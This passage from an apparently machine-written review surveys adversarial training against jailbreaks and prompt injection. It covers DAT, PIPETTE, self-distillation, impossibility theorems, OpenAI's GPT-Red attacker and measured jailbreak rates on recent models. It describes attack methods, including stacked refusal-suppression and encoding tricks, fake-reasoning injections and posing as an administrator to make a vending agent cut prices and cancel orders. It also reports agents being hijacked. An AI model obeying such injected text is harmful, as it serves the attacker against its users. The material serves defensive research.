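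| Training | GCG | PAIR | Random edits | Plain request | Diffusion prompts | Any of the five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 39% | 30% | 99% | 33% | 98% | 100% |
| Embedding attacks | 4% | 13% | 0% | 0% | 88% | 88% |
| Latent adversarial training | 9% | 15% | 0% | 1% | 94% | 94% |
| Circuit breakers | 3% | 9% | 56% | 13% | 92% | 94% |
| MixAT (embedding and text attacks) | 4% | 3% | 2% | 1% | 77% | 77% |
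| Diffusion prompts alone | 20% | 13% | 88% | 4% | 23% | 88% |
| DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 2% | 32% | 36% |

On Qwen2.5-14B, at least one attack still worked on 18% of requests after DAT, compared with 75% after MixAT.

Almost all of DAT's advantage is on diffusion prompts, which come from the same diffusion model that wrote its training prompts. MixAT did slightly better on GCG, PAIR and the plain request. The results show that DAT covers an attack family that earlier methods missed, but not that it covers natural language in general. The tests did not include the past-tense and translated requests that motivated the work.

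A further experiment better supports the argument about coverage. When Hu and colleagues trained on 16 different diffusion prompts per behaviour instead of 1, the success rate of that attack fell from 54% to 22%. When they used the 16 *least* effective prompts per behaviour, the rate was 61%, so those prompts protected the model no better than a single good prompt.

### Thousands of copies of the same attack

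Automated attackers can produce training data in bulk, but more data doesn't guarantee a better defence. He et al. compared two published attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, which both use reinforcement learning to train a language model to write prompt injections. They ran each attacker against the small model Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks and kept every injection that worked. They then used reinforcement learning to train a separate copy of Qwen3-4B on each attacker's successful injections.

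The test used 40 tasks from AgentDojo and three attacks that were absent from training. One was a static attack that imitates chat formatting, and the other two were adaptive searches with about 250 tries per task. The last row of the table gives the result for whichever attack did best.

| | RL-Hammer | PISmith |
|---|---|---|
| Practice tasks broken at least once | 33.39% | 68.75% |
| Working injections collected | 4,282 | 7,132 |
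| Test tasks hijacked after training | 11 of 40 (27.5%) | 19 of 40 (47.5%) |

PISmith broke twice as many practice tasks, but training on its attacks produced the weaker defence. However, both rates are very uncertain because there were only 40 tasks. Using the Wilson method, a standard one for proportions, the 95% intervals are 16% to 43% for 11 of 40 and 33% to 63% for 19 of 40. If the two tests are treated as independent samples, the interval for the difference is about −1 to 39 points. A task-by-task comparison could be more precise, since both copies faced the same tasks, but chance differences between training runs add further uncertainty.

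He and colleagues repeated the comparison with supervised fine-tuning and with a second model, Llama 3.1 8B. Training on PISmith's collection led to one more hijacked task in one case, two more in another and one fewer in the third. So there is decent evidence that training on more attacks does not necessarily help, but only weak evidence that it does harm. The 40 tasks are also unusually hard, because the researchers chose tasks where static attacks had succeeded against Qwen3-4B before it was trained to resist attacks. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, rightly treats the figures as a stress test of known weak spots.

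He et al. attribute the remaining gap to repetition, since both attackers tended to keep rephrasing a strategy that already worked. Both have incentives to vary their wording, not their strategy. RL-Hammer's developers reported that it satisfied these incentives by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

To measure variety of strategy instead, He and colleagues had a language model describe how each successful injection redirects the agent, leaving out details such as account numbers. A program turned the descriptions into vectors and looked for 32 basic strategies that it could combine, a few at a time, to approximately rebuild each description. Another language model then rated how fully the best-matching strategies explain any new injection. This rating, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, is the explainability score. A reworded old trick should score near 1 and a new strategy near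 0.

The researchers used this score to check whether the two attackers kept learning. At intervals during each run, they built a dictionary of strategies from every successful injection so far and measured how well it explained the unseen static attack. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20. PISmith's score stopped rising or drifted down after the first two of nine checks.

He and colleagues' own system, PIPETTE, pays its attacker an extra reward for each injection:

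$$r = s\,(1-\mathrm{ES})$$

Here $s$ is 1 if the injection works and 0 if it fails, and ES is the explainability score against the current dictionary. A working injection with a new strategy earns the most. The system rebuilds the dictionary every 25 training steps but keeps the old strategies, so the attacker can't keep earning the bonus for the same strategy. With this reward, the score on the unseen attack reached about 0.60 on Qwen3-4B. The copy trained on PIPETTE's attacks with the same reinforcement learning as before lost 8 of the 40 tasks.

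This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it. PIPETTE's attacker also collected the most injections (8,299) and drew twelve practice tasks per step, while the other two drew four, so a wider range of tasks may account for part of the benefit. Nobody has checked the language model's ratings against human ones. He and colleagues say they have not shown that poor coverage is the only cause.

The full system changes the defender's training too. Before each action, the agent checks whether the latest material contains instructions and whether the planned action serves the user's task. Training also scores each token $y_j$ that the agent writes:

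$$r_{\mathrm{tok}}(y_j)=\log\frac{\pi(y_j\mid\text{hint to ignore the injection})}{\pi(y_j\mid\text{hint to follow the injection})}$$

$\pi$ is the probability the agent itself assigns to the token, given everything it has read and written so far plus one of the two hints. Tokens that are more likely under the first hint than under the second get a higher reward, so training can correct the step where the agent went wrong.

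The next table gives the share of the 40 tasks on which each of two adaptive attacks succeeded. Each cell lists TAP first, then a genetic search like the one Nasr and colleagues used. SecOPD trains an agent to imitate a teacher that receives the same data without the injection.

| Model | Before | Another trained defence | PIPETTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.5%, 17.5% | 2.5%, 12.5% (Meta-SecAlign) | 0%, 2.5% |
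| Qwen3.6-27B | 40%, 70% | 15%, 30% (SecOPD) | 2.5%, 5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 50%, 92.5% | not tested | 5%, 10% |

The remaining 0% to 10% is at most four of the 40 tasks, and by the rule of three, zero failures in 40 is compatible with a true failure rate as high as about 7%. A model with only 4 billion parameters wrote the attacks, so they were fairly weak. Nasr and colleagues' search reached 96% on the large version of Meta-SecAlign, while the same kind of search reached 12.5% on the small version here. The models and tasks differ, but a stronger attacker could well get past 10% on PIPETTE.

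### Are new attacks made of old parts?

He and colleagues took the idea of a strategy dictionary from *Adversarial Déjà Vu* (Dabas, Huynh and colleagues, 2026), which applies it to jailbreaks. Dabas, Huynh and colleagues hypothesized that new jailbreaks mostly recombine skills from earlier ones. To test this, they extracted the skills in 32 attack papers published over two years and compressed them into a dictionary. Combinations of a few earlier skills explained unseen attacks well, and the explanations improved as the dictionary covered more skills.

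A model may resist most uses of each known trick and still fail when an attacker combines them. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) tested three simple tricks on GPT-4 with 32 harmful requests. Asking the model to begin with an agreeable phrase worked on 22% of the requests, forbidding common refusal phrases worked on 25%, and encoding the request worked on 34%. Using all three together worked on 56%, and adding constraints on style, content and format raised this to 94%.

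If the hypothesis is right, developers have a manageable number of skills to cover, but even 32 skills allow 5,488 combinations of up to three. Dabas and colleagues therefore train on varied combinations instead of individual attacks. They report that this makes models much more resistant to unseen attacks, including multi-turn ones, with little over-refusal. They conclude that covering more skills matters more than adding data.

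The training result is the stronger evidence, because a larger dictionary should explain almost anything better, and a sufficiently general description of a skill will fit many attacks in hindsight. An attack can also get past a model trained on its parts even when a human reader would find the combination familiar.

### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

Wei and colleagues proposed two reasons why safety training fails even when developers know about the attacks. The first, which they call competing objectives, is that developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and an attacker can write a prompt that sets safety against the other two. For example, a prompt can include a harmless-looking instruction to open with enthusiasm, and if the model follows it, a refusal becomes an unlikely continuation. When Wei and colleagues replaced the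 enthusiastic opening with "Hello!", the attack's success rate on GPT-4 fell from 22% to 6%. Another attack gave the model rules against using refusal phrases, and its success rate fell from 25% to zero when they reversed those rules.

The second reason, mismatched generalisation, is that a model learns general abilities from far more varied text than its safety training contains. GPT-4 could read harmful requests in Base64, which encodes text as letters, digits and a few symbols, but it refused them less reliably than plain-text ones. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly couldn't understand such requests. Wei and colleagues infer that making models larger won't solve the problem by itself, since safety training has to cover each new ability.

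Training a model against one family of attacks can leave it open to others. Claude v1.3, which Anthropic had apparently trained to refuse harmful role play, resisted every role-play attack and even refused a harmless request in the same format. But for each of the 32 harmful requests, at least one of 28 attacks worked on it.

Wei and colleagues had no access to the models' training and call their confirmation of the two causes indirect. Later results also suggest that one cause is easier to address than the other. Franco's tests of recent Anthropic models showed that encoded requests now almost never work on the strongest models, so training can probably fill particular gaps in coverage. Competing objectives are harder to remove, because a useful model must still follow instructions. But the large fall in success rates since 2023 shows that attacks can be made to work less often even while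 this conflict remains.

### Refusals that depend on the first few words

Safety training can act mainly on the first few tokens of a reply, according to earlier work cited by Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski in *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (2026). They looked for this effect in the version of Qwen2.5-14B that Hu and colleagues had trained with DAT. They took 59 answers in which the original model complied with harmful requests, and made the trained model continue from the first few tokens of each.

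Without a forced opening, the trained model almost always refused. After eight forced tokens, it no longer refused directly. It sometimes complied, but mostly it stopped or repeated itself, so the training had disrupted the harmful answer without teaching the model to return to refusing. Out of 100,000 replies to plain harmful requests, 99.66% were the same refusal, word for word.

Akhondzadeh and colleagues explain this mathematically. Let $r(w)$ be the probability that the model ends up refusing after writing the opening $w$. Training on a fixed refusal sets the model's probabilities along that refusal, and DAT also lowers its probabilities along one harmful response. The researchers prove that two models can have the same training loss even though $r(w)=1$ for one and $r(w)=0$ for the other, as long as $w$ and its continuations lie off those paths. The proof assumes that probabilities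 after different openings can vary independently. In a real network they depend on the same weights, so the model might learn to refuse after $w$ anyway, but the training objective doesn't require it.

Their method, adversarial self-distillation, trains the model on whatever it actually writes under attack. The model being trained, or student, receives the attacked prompt $\tilde{x}$ and writes a response $y$. A frozen copy, the teacher, receives the plain request $x$, which it normally refuses. If a judge finds the response harmful, training reduces

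$$\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(p_{\mathrm{student}}(\cdot\mid\tilde{x},y_{<t})\,\big\|\,p_{\mathrm{teacher}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\bigr)$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the student's probabilities for the next token are from the teacher's, and $y_{<t}$ is the response so far. (The implementation averages over tokens and simplifies the distributions.) At each point in a harmful answer, the student thus learns what the teacher would write next, which is often the start of a refusal. If the expected sum of these differences after an opening $w$ is $K(w)$, the two models' probabilities of refusing from there differ by at most $\sqrt{K(w)/2}$. This helps only if the teacher would refuse from there.

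After this training, Qwen2.5-14B refused more often than the DAT version at every tested length of forced opening. At least one attack still worked on 14% of 100 requests, compared with 44% for DAT. On Llama 3 8B, the rates were 8% and 47%.

The comparison is tilted towards the new method, though, because Akhondzadeh and colleagues' training data included PAIR, the prompt-rewriting attack, and DAT's did not. PAIR accounts for most of DAT's failures here, succeeding 35% of the time on Qwen and 38% on Llama, against 0% and 8% in Hu and colleagues' own test. On Qwen, the two methods did equally well against diffusion prompts, which were in both training sets. Some of the improvement may therefore come from broader training data rather than better recovery.

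### The cost of training harder

Akhondzadeh and colleagues' tests also show that making a model more robust can make it refuse safe prompts. The last column below is the share of 250 safe prompts from XSTest that the model answered. XSTest measures over-refusal using safe questions that resemble harmful ones.

| Model and training | Requests broken by at least one attack | Safe prompts answered |
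|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, none added | 100% | 84% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, DAT | 44% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, self-distillation | 14% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, DAT then self-distillation | 1% | 35% |
| Llama 3 8B, none added | 100% | 80% |
| Llama 3 8B, circuit breakers | 98% | 79% |
| Llama 3 8B, DAT | 47% | 42% |
| Llama 3 8B, self-distillation | 8% | 44% |

Every version that resisted a large share of the attacks answered at most half of the safe prompts. Self-distillation raised Qwen's refusal rate on prompts that used violent words figuratively from 4% to 64%. The retrained model described terminating a Python process as inappropriate but still gave the commands for doing it. Yet its score on MMLU, the general-knowledge test, fell by less than one point.

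Further training makes the model refuse more safe prompts. After three rounds of training on fixed refusals, no attack worked on Llama for the requests used in training, but the model answered only 3.6% of the safe prompts. A penalty for departing from the original behaviour on ordinary conversations greatly reduces these refusals. After one round of self-distillation, Llama answered 75.6% of the safe prompts with the penalty and none without it.

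For agents, the equivalent side effect is abandoned work. He and colleagues measured how many of 97 ordinary AgentDojo tasks a model completed with no attack present. Llama 3.1 8B completed 40.2% before training on RL-Hammer's attacks. Afterward, it completed 29.9% if trained with reinforcement learning and 15.5% if trained with supervised fine-tuning. One likely reason for the drop under reinforcement learning is the single score for a whole task, discussed earlier.

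The trade-off isn't fixed. With PIPETTE's checks and token-level feedback, Llama completed 41.2% of the tasks and Qwen3-4B completed 65.0%, up from 61.9% before training. On Llama, self-distillation also beat DAT on both measures. The trade-off may be milder for injections than for jailbreaks, because the right behaviour is always to carry out the user's task, whereas the line between a harmful request and a harmless one is often unclear.

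### What impossibility arguments prove

Some researchers argue that training of this kind can never close the gap completely. Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, start from the observation that most safety training suppresses harmful abilities without removing them. In effect, it multiplies the old probability of each response $y$ by some positive weight:

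$$P_{\mathrm{new}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\; w(x,y)\,P_{\mathrm{old}}(y\mid x),\qquad w(x,y)>0$$

Any harmful response that was possible before training is then still possible afterwards. There is also some practical evidence. After self-distillation, the most common remaining failure on Llama was the plain request, which still produced a harmful answer within 1,000 tries for 5% of requests, even though the training data included it.

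But a probability above zero can still be too small to matter. Dutt and colleagues also tested several models behind filters, and as the filters were allowed to examine more candidate responses, the measured rate of harmful output fell and then levelled off above zero. However, they judged the responses with a list of keywords, and false alarms alone could have kept the measured rate above zero.

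A small probability matters more if an attacker can raise it. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove that this is possible under certain assumptions. They treat the model as a mixture of a badly behaved part $P_-$ and a well-behaved part $P_+$:

$$P=\alpha P_-+(1-\alpha)P_+$$

Training can make $\alpha$ tiny. The attacker then writes a prompt $s$ in the style of the bad part. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the model continues as the bad part become

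$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}$$

Let $\beta$ be the least that each further sentence adds, on average, to the logarithm of the second fraction. The bad part then takes over after roughly $\log(1/\alpha)/\beta$ sentences. The exact theorem scores behaviour from −1 (worst) to 1 and lets $\gamma$, a negative number, be the highest average score the bad part can have. A prompt of

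$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha}+\log\frac{1}{\epsilon}+\log 4\right)$$

sentences is enough to bring the whole model's average score below $\gamma+\epsilon$.

The prompt an attacker needs grows only logarithmically as the bad part gets rarer. Making the bad part a thousand times rarer adds just $\log(1000)/\beta$, or about $6.9/\beta$, to the prompt's length. Wolf and colleagues estimate that $\beta$ is between 5 and 20 for Llama models, so the attacker would need at most about one and a half more sentences. Drawing $n$ responses and returning the best-behaved one adds only $\log(n)/\beta$. In a conversation, the model's own refusals make good behaviour more likely again, so the attacker has to write more.

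Wolf and colleagues tested the prediction on Llama 2 13B chat. They fine-tuned a copy to express an undesirable trait and used it as a stand-in for the model's bad part, which nobody can extract. Prompts written by the copy made the original model express the trait after about three sentences, close to the predicted length. The traits, such as opposition to immigration, were much milder than the dangerous content that developers train hardest against.

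The theorem applies only if part of the model behaves badly after every possible prompt, and if each further sentence keeps distinguishing that part from the good part. Adversarial training could make the first condition false if it taught the model to return to good behaviour even after a long run of bad text. Self-distillation is meant to do something like this, but the results so far are only partial.

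The theorem also concerns only a model on its own, while a developer can add a filter that reads prompts and responses. Dutt and colleagues cite results showing that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some harmful prompts can be indistinguishable from harmless ones to any efficient filter. These prompts are specially constructed so that the model can decode them but the filter cannot. Wei and colleagues had already reached a similar practical conclusion, that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect. The cryptographic argument would not apply to a filter with the same abilities and information as the model, but such a filter could cost about as much to run as the model itself.

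## How much weakness remains in the largest current models?

The strongest commercial models now resist the great majority of attacks, including many adaptive ones, but all of them still fail sometimes. In OpenAI's own tests, an attacking model trained to write prompt injections succeeds on about 0.2% of tries against GPT-6 Astra, which the company released in September 2026. In an outside test that allowed 15 tries per scenario, the attack success rate (ASR) on the same model was 8.5%. Automated jailbreaks got harmful answers from three recent Anthropic models in about 3% to 8% of attempts. Because these figures come from finished products, they don't measure how much of the improvement came from adversarial training.

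### What size buys

Commercial models differ in much more than size. To study size on its own, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, attacked two families of open models that come in many sizes. The Pythia models ranged from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and the Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 14 billion. The researchers mostly turned the models into classifiers, such as spam filters, because even tiny models can do such tasks well. The attacks add a short string of tokens to the input. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of examples the model gets right without the attack but wrong with it.

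Without adversarial training, larger models resisted attacks better on some tasks but not on others. In judging whether film reviews were positive, the smallest Pythia model fell to the suffix-search attack GCG almost every time, and the largest less than 20% of the time. But in spam detection, a model with 6.7 billion parameters did worse than one with 124 million, and in comparing the lengths of two words, size made no visible difference.

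Size helped more once the researchers trained the models on attacks. Larger models needed fewer adversarial examples to reach a given level of resistance, and their resistance often carried over better to a new kind of attack. They still needed more total computation, because each example takes more computation to process in a larger model.

Howe and colleagues also asked who gains when attacker and defender both spend more. Let $D$ be the computation the developer spends on adversarial training, and $A$ the computation per example that an attacker needs to succeed 2% of the time. On a plot with logarithmic axes, the slope of the curve relating them says how fast the attacker's costs rise. If the slope is a constant $s$, then

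$$A = c\,D^{s}$$

The slope $s$ was below 1 at every model size, so doubling the training compute less than doubled the compute needed for an attack. If $s$ were 0.5, for instance, the developer would have to quadruple the training compute to double what an attack needs. An attacker who increases compute by the same factor as the developer therefore gradually gets ahead.

The curves moved in the developer's favour as models grew, which corresponds to a larger $c$. If this trend continued, attacking a sufficiently large trained model would eventually take more computation than defending it. This is a long extrapolation, since the trained models in these comparisons had at most about 7 billion parameters and the attacks were all suffixes. The slope also doesn't account for the developer training only once, while this attacker must spend computation on every example unless one suffix works on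 many inputs, as it did in the Purple Problem.

### How GPT-Red learns to attack

OpenAI has tried the expensive version of adversarial training, in which the attacker is a leading model. GPT-Red, the attacker in the training loop described earlier, started as a copy of GPT-5.5. Wallace and colleagues gave it two tools. One is a terminal, where it can write and edit attacks or program a generator of many versions. The other inserts a draft attack into the defender's task and returns what the defender did, often with the probability of each token and comments from judge models.

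In an experiment, an attacker with no special training broke more tasks by testing and revising drafts in this way than by making the same number of independent tries. The advantage grew with the number of tries.

The rules limit the attacker to roughly what an outsider could do. It may change one tool result or a small set of unprotected files, such as a downloaded market report, but not the user's configuration file. It usually sees the user's latest message and the text it is about to alter. Some tasks limit the attack's length or format. An attacker free to rewrite everything the defender reads could win easily without finding any weakness that matters in practice. GPT-Red still has an advantage over most real attackers, who can't see token probabilities or a full record of the defender's actions.

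For jailbreaks, a rubric scores how close the defender's answer is to the most harmful possible answer. The attacker is rewarded for raising this score and the defender for lowering it. Wallace and colleagues reject conversations that no user would plausibly have. They also reject attacks that already contain the harmful material and only ask for a translation, since the answer would tell the user nothing new.

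In early runs with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. PIPETTE addresses the same problem by rewarding new strategies, while Wallace and colleagues trained the attacker against many defenders, each resistant to different attacks. To test the effect, they took attacks that an early version of the attacker had found against one of nine fixed defenders and replayed them on the other eight. Many failed, so the attacker had learned to look for each defender's weaknesses.

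Controlled experiments on a smaller model support training the attacker along with the defender. The defender became more resistant to held-out direct injections when the attacker was also learning than when it was a fixed model. This was true with or without the testing tool. During training, the attacker's success rate fell whenever the defender learned to resist a strategy, then rose again when the attacker found another. Early attacks were blunt commands to ignore instructions. Later ones included fake reasoning, in which planted text imitates the defender's private reasoning so that the defender treats the attacker's plan as its own.

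The finished attacker, GPT-Red, was very effective against older models. Wallace and colleagues tested it on scenarios from a public competition held in late 2025, in which people tried to plant injections in material that AI agents read. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red found working attacks on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for the human competitors. Being able to query the defending model explains some of this gap. As an attacker, GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human competitors without that ability and much better with it.

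GPT-Red also successfully attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office, taking messages from customers and setting prices. After practising in a simulation, GPT-Red posed as a trusted administrator and got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order.

### What GPT-5.6 still fell for

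OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks in training GPT-5.6. Wallace and colleagues ranked a collection of attacks by how often each succeeded against a defender, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing. They also left one data set from each broad area, such as web search, and all of agentic coding out of this training. The tests therefore vary in how closely they resemble the training data.

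| Test of GPT-5.6 | What was new to the model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger half of attacks, held-out data sets, agentic coding | Stronger attacks or different tasks | Resisted just over 50% to 89% |
| GPT-Red attacking afresh in the competition's scenarios | The scenarios | Under 4% of tries succeeded |
| Replayed human attacks from the competition | The scenarios and the attackers | None succeeded |
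| Collected fake-reasoning attacks | Little, since GPT-Red's training produced similar ones | Resisted 95.9% |

The first row best shows what the training left unfixed. On the hardest of these sets, almost half of the attacks still worked. Wallace and colleagues say that labelling errors and ambiguous cases keep any model from a perfect score, so the true failure rate may be somewhat lower. Splitting attacks by strength is a tougher test than splitting them at random, but the same attacker wrote both halves, so the two halves may share many strategies.

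The fake-reasoning result is the most dramatic, because GPT-5.1 had resisted only 5.2% of the same attacks. OpenAI had trained GPT-5.1 to put the developer's instructions above the user's, but not on attacks from a strong automated attacker. However, the two models are several generations apart, so other changes could explain some of the difference. The attacks also came from a run that had specialised in fake reasoning, so we should expect an older model to score very low. The result shows that OpenAI fixed a known weakness, but it is much weaker evidence about weaknesses that GPT-Red hasn't found.

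The human attacks show little about adaptive attackers, because people wrote them against other models and OpenAI replayed them. The test in which GPT-Red wrote new attacks against GPT-5.6 is more informative. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that indirect injections in this test succeeded 3.77% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship version, 3.32% against the cheaper Terra and 2.94% against Luna, the cheapest. The most capable version was the easiest to hijack, by a small margin. GPT-Red's direct injections succeeded against Sol about 0.05% of the time.

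GPT-Red found a working attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, while 3.77% of its individual tries against GPT-5.6 Sol worked, so the two figures don't show how far its success rate fell. If every try against Sol had a 3.77% chance of success, 50 independent tries would produce at least one success about 85% of the time. The real figure would be lower if the weakness is concentrated in a few scenarios. The Decoder also points out that a sizeable number of attacks would get through over hundreds or thousands of attempts. Real attacks should be harder, however, because OpenAI ran this exercise without the protections that surround the model in its products.

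GPT-Red had less training on images, on attacks spread over several turns and on jailbreaks. GPT-5.6 Sol shows a matching pattern, doing only about as well as its recent predecessors against multi-turn jailbreaks in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model. OpenAI calls these results directional because it was still revising the test, but they are consistent with the view that very heavy training on injections does little to protect against attacks that work differently.

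### From GPT-5.6 to GPT-6

OpenAI's older tests reuse known injections. In one set, the injections are hidden in services such as email and calendars ("connectors"), and in a harder set, they are hidden in search results and the output of other tools. The table gives the share of injections each model resisted.

| Test | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connectors | 64.9% | 97.1% | 99.8% | 100% |
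| Search and tool output | 42.3% | 56.8% | 69.7% | 91.0% |

OpenAI has since dropped both tests because recent models do too well on them. Sol got a perfect score on the first but was still vulnerable, since GPT-Red could write injections that worked on it.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of GPT-Red's indirect injections, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The failure rate fell about eighteenfold, from 3.77% to 0.21%. Astra also resisted 99.99% of direct injections. If each try were independent and equally likely to succeed, at least one of 50 indirect injections would succeed about 10% of the time against Astra, compared with 85% against Sol. This is a large improvement against an adaptive attacker, but OpenAI also trained Astra with the GPT-Red approach, so its training and this test used closely related attackers.

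A test by Gray Swan, a company that specialises in attacking AI systems, is more independent. It used 1,810 selected attacks from its 2026 competitions, aimed at agents that write code, use tools or operate a computer. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% for Astra with its safeguards switched on. This is about a threefold improvement, compared with eighteenfold in the earlier test. The two tests count success differently, but if training helps most against the attacker it used, we would expect a smaller gain against outside attacks.

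OpenAI also collected a fixed set of jailbreaks that attacking models had written against its earlier models. The next table shows the share of these attacks in which each model refused to give unsafe help. GPT-6 Sol is a cheaper model related to Astra, not a new version of the old flagship.

| Category | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 97.3% | 85.8% |
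| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% |
| Violence, moderate | 21.6% | 94.7% | 89.5% |
| Violence, severe | 48.3% | 98.3% | 90.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 59.0% | 91.5% | 79.8% |

We can infer little about ordinary use from GPT-5.6 Sol's seemingly alarming scores, because OpenAI chose prompts meant to defeat models of that age. For Astra, these prompts are static attacks written against other models. Half of the prompts in each category came from an attacker whose output OpenAI had kept out of training. This is a good design, but the table combines the two halves, so a reader can't tell whether most of Astra's remaining failures came from that attacker.

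Astra also improved at resisting adaptive jailbreaks over several turns from attackers quite different from those used in training. But when OpenAI searched for new jailbreaks on the protected system, it found some that got the system to help develop software exploits, and it then added countermeasures. OpenAI had privileged access to the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies during these searches, and one part of the work took an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours. Four private testing companies with less access found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. Breaking the complete system therefore seems to take far more effort than breaking the model alone, but it still seems possible.

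The most widely quoted figures for GPT-6 Sol are harder to trace. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives the model's resistance as 99.99% for direct injections and 97.13% for indirect ones. Cross takes the indirect figure from the CellCog blog's analysis of OpenAI's system card and dates OpenAI's report to 7 October, but the original source is an appendix that OpenAI added to the Astra card on 22 September. The appendix measures resistance per attempt, so 97.13% would mean that about 2.9% of individual injections succeeded, not that 2.9% of agents are open to attack.

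There is also some reason to doubt the indirect figures. Cross gives 95.80% for GPT-6 Luna, taken from the same blog. That would be worse than the 97.06% implied by TechRepublic's figure for GPT-5.6 Luna, but OpenAI says both new models improve substantially on their predecessors. A harder version of the test could explain the discrepancy. Unless that is confirmed, it is safer to treat 97.13% as a rough, second-hand figure and not compare it closely with results for other models.

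### One model in two settings

A model's resistance to injections also depends heavily on the application around it. Willison describes a public challenge in which people emailed an AI agent, trying to make it leak a secret. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and had instructions never to reveal credentials or obey commands in emails. Nobody had succeeded after 6,000 attempts.

Anthropic's own results for the same model are much worse when it operates a graphical interface. According to SuperAlign, a blog that summarises the model's system card, injections succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt. Within 200 attempts the figure rose to 78.6%, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. If every scenario had been equally weak, 200 independent attempts at 17.8% would have broken practically all of them. Without the extra safeguards, the attacks still failed in about a fifth of scenarios,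 so some were much harder to attack than others.

The two results are compatible. The email agent had a narrow job and clear rules, and most people attacking it probably didn't use a trained attacker or a long automated search. An agent that reads whatever appears on a screen gives an attacker more places to plant text. Willison thinks developers' training has made injections much harder to carry out, but still advises against using such agents where one successful attack could do irreversible damage.

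### Jailbreaks on three Anthropic models

The most detailed outside evidence on jailbreaks comes from the study of Anthropic models mentioned earlier, *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*. Nicola Franco, of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence (AI4I), compared Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and the newer Fable 5.1 on 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. An open model without safety restrictions carried out the attacks, using four families described earlier: the rewriting attacks TAP (up to three rounds) and PAIR (up to 12 rounds in eight parallel streams), a single attempt at persuasion (PAP), and the six static disguises.

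Four of Franco's five judge models had to agree that a response was a jailbreak, and they were given only responses that a scoring model had flagged during the attacks. Fable 5.1 was tested only with TAP and PAP. The PAIR runs on the other two models were incomplete, with success rates of 7.7% on Opus 4.8 and 4.7% on Fable 5 for the requests tested. In the table, "answered only" excludes attempts that got an empty response.

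| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | not tested |
| TAP | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| PAP | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| TAP and PAP combined | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| TAP, answered only | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
| PAP, answered only | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |

The newest model did worst on the two attack families that all three models faced. Sampling error can't explain this, because the 95% margins on the combined rates are at most about 0.6 percentage points, even if the two attacks on each request count as one observation.

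The change of attacking model mentioned earlier might explain part of it. Franco tested Fable 5.1 several months after the others, with Qwen3.8-27B instead of the older Qwen3-32B. He argues that a stronger attacker should have raised success rates about equally for TAP and PAP, yet the rate rose eighteenfold for PAP and less than twofold for TAP. That argument isn't convincing. PAP gets one try, so everything depends on how persuasively the attacker writes, while TAP can recover from a poor first draft. (Franco also says that the TAP gap between the two Fable models disappears among answered prompts, but his own figures are 9.74% and 12.07%.)

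There is better evidence that the models themselves changed. TAP's success on requests about child safety fell from 10.2% on Fable 5 to 5.5% on Fable 5.1, even though Fable 5.1 faced the newer attacker, which is stronger and should not have lowered the success rate. Running the newer attacker against Fable 5 would show how much of the drop came from the model, but Franco has not done this. The comparison between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 is easier to interpret because both faced the same attacker in the same round.

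None of these comparisons isolates the effect of adversarial training. Franco had access only to the models' responses, and the models differ in many ways besides the attacks they trained on. Static disguises failed almost completely, which is consistent with training on such attacks, but better general understanding or another safeguard could produce the same result.

Part of Fable 5's lead comes from its empty responses. It returned a non-empty response to 56.1% of the TAP and PAP attempts, compared with 91.0% for Opus 4.8 and 76.4% for Fable 5.1. Among attempts that got a non-empty response, TAP succeeded about as often against Fable 5 as against Opus 4.8. Franco therefore attributes much of Fable 5's advantage against TAP to how often it responds. An empty response still protects against a harmful request, so the success rates over all attempts are the right measure of danger. But the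 test contained no harmless requests, so it can't show whether Fable 5 also returns empty responses to those. The success rates among answered attempts are also harder to compare because the answered prompts differ from model to model.

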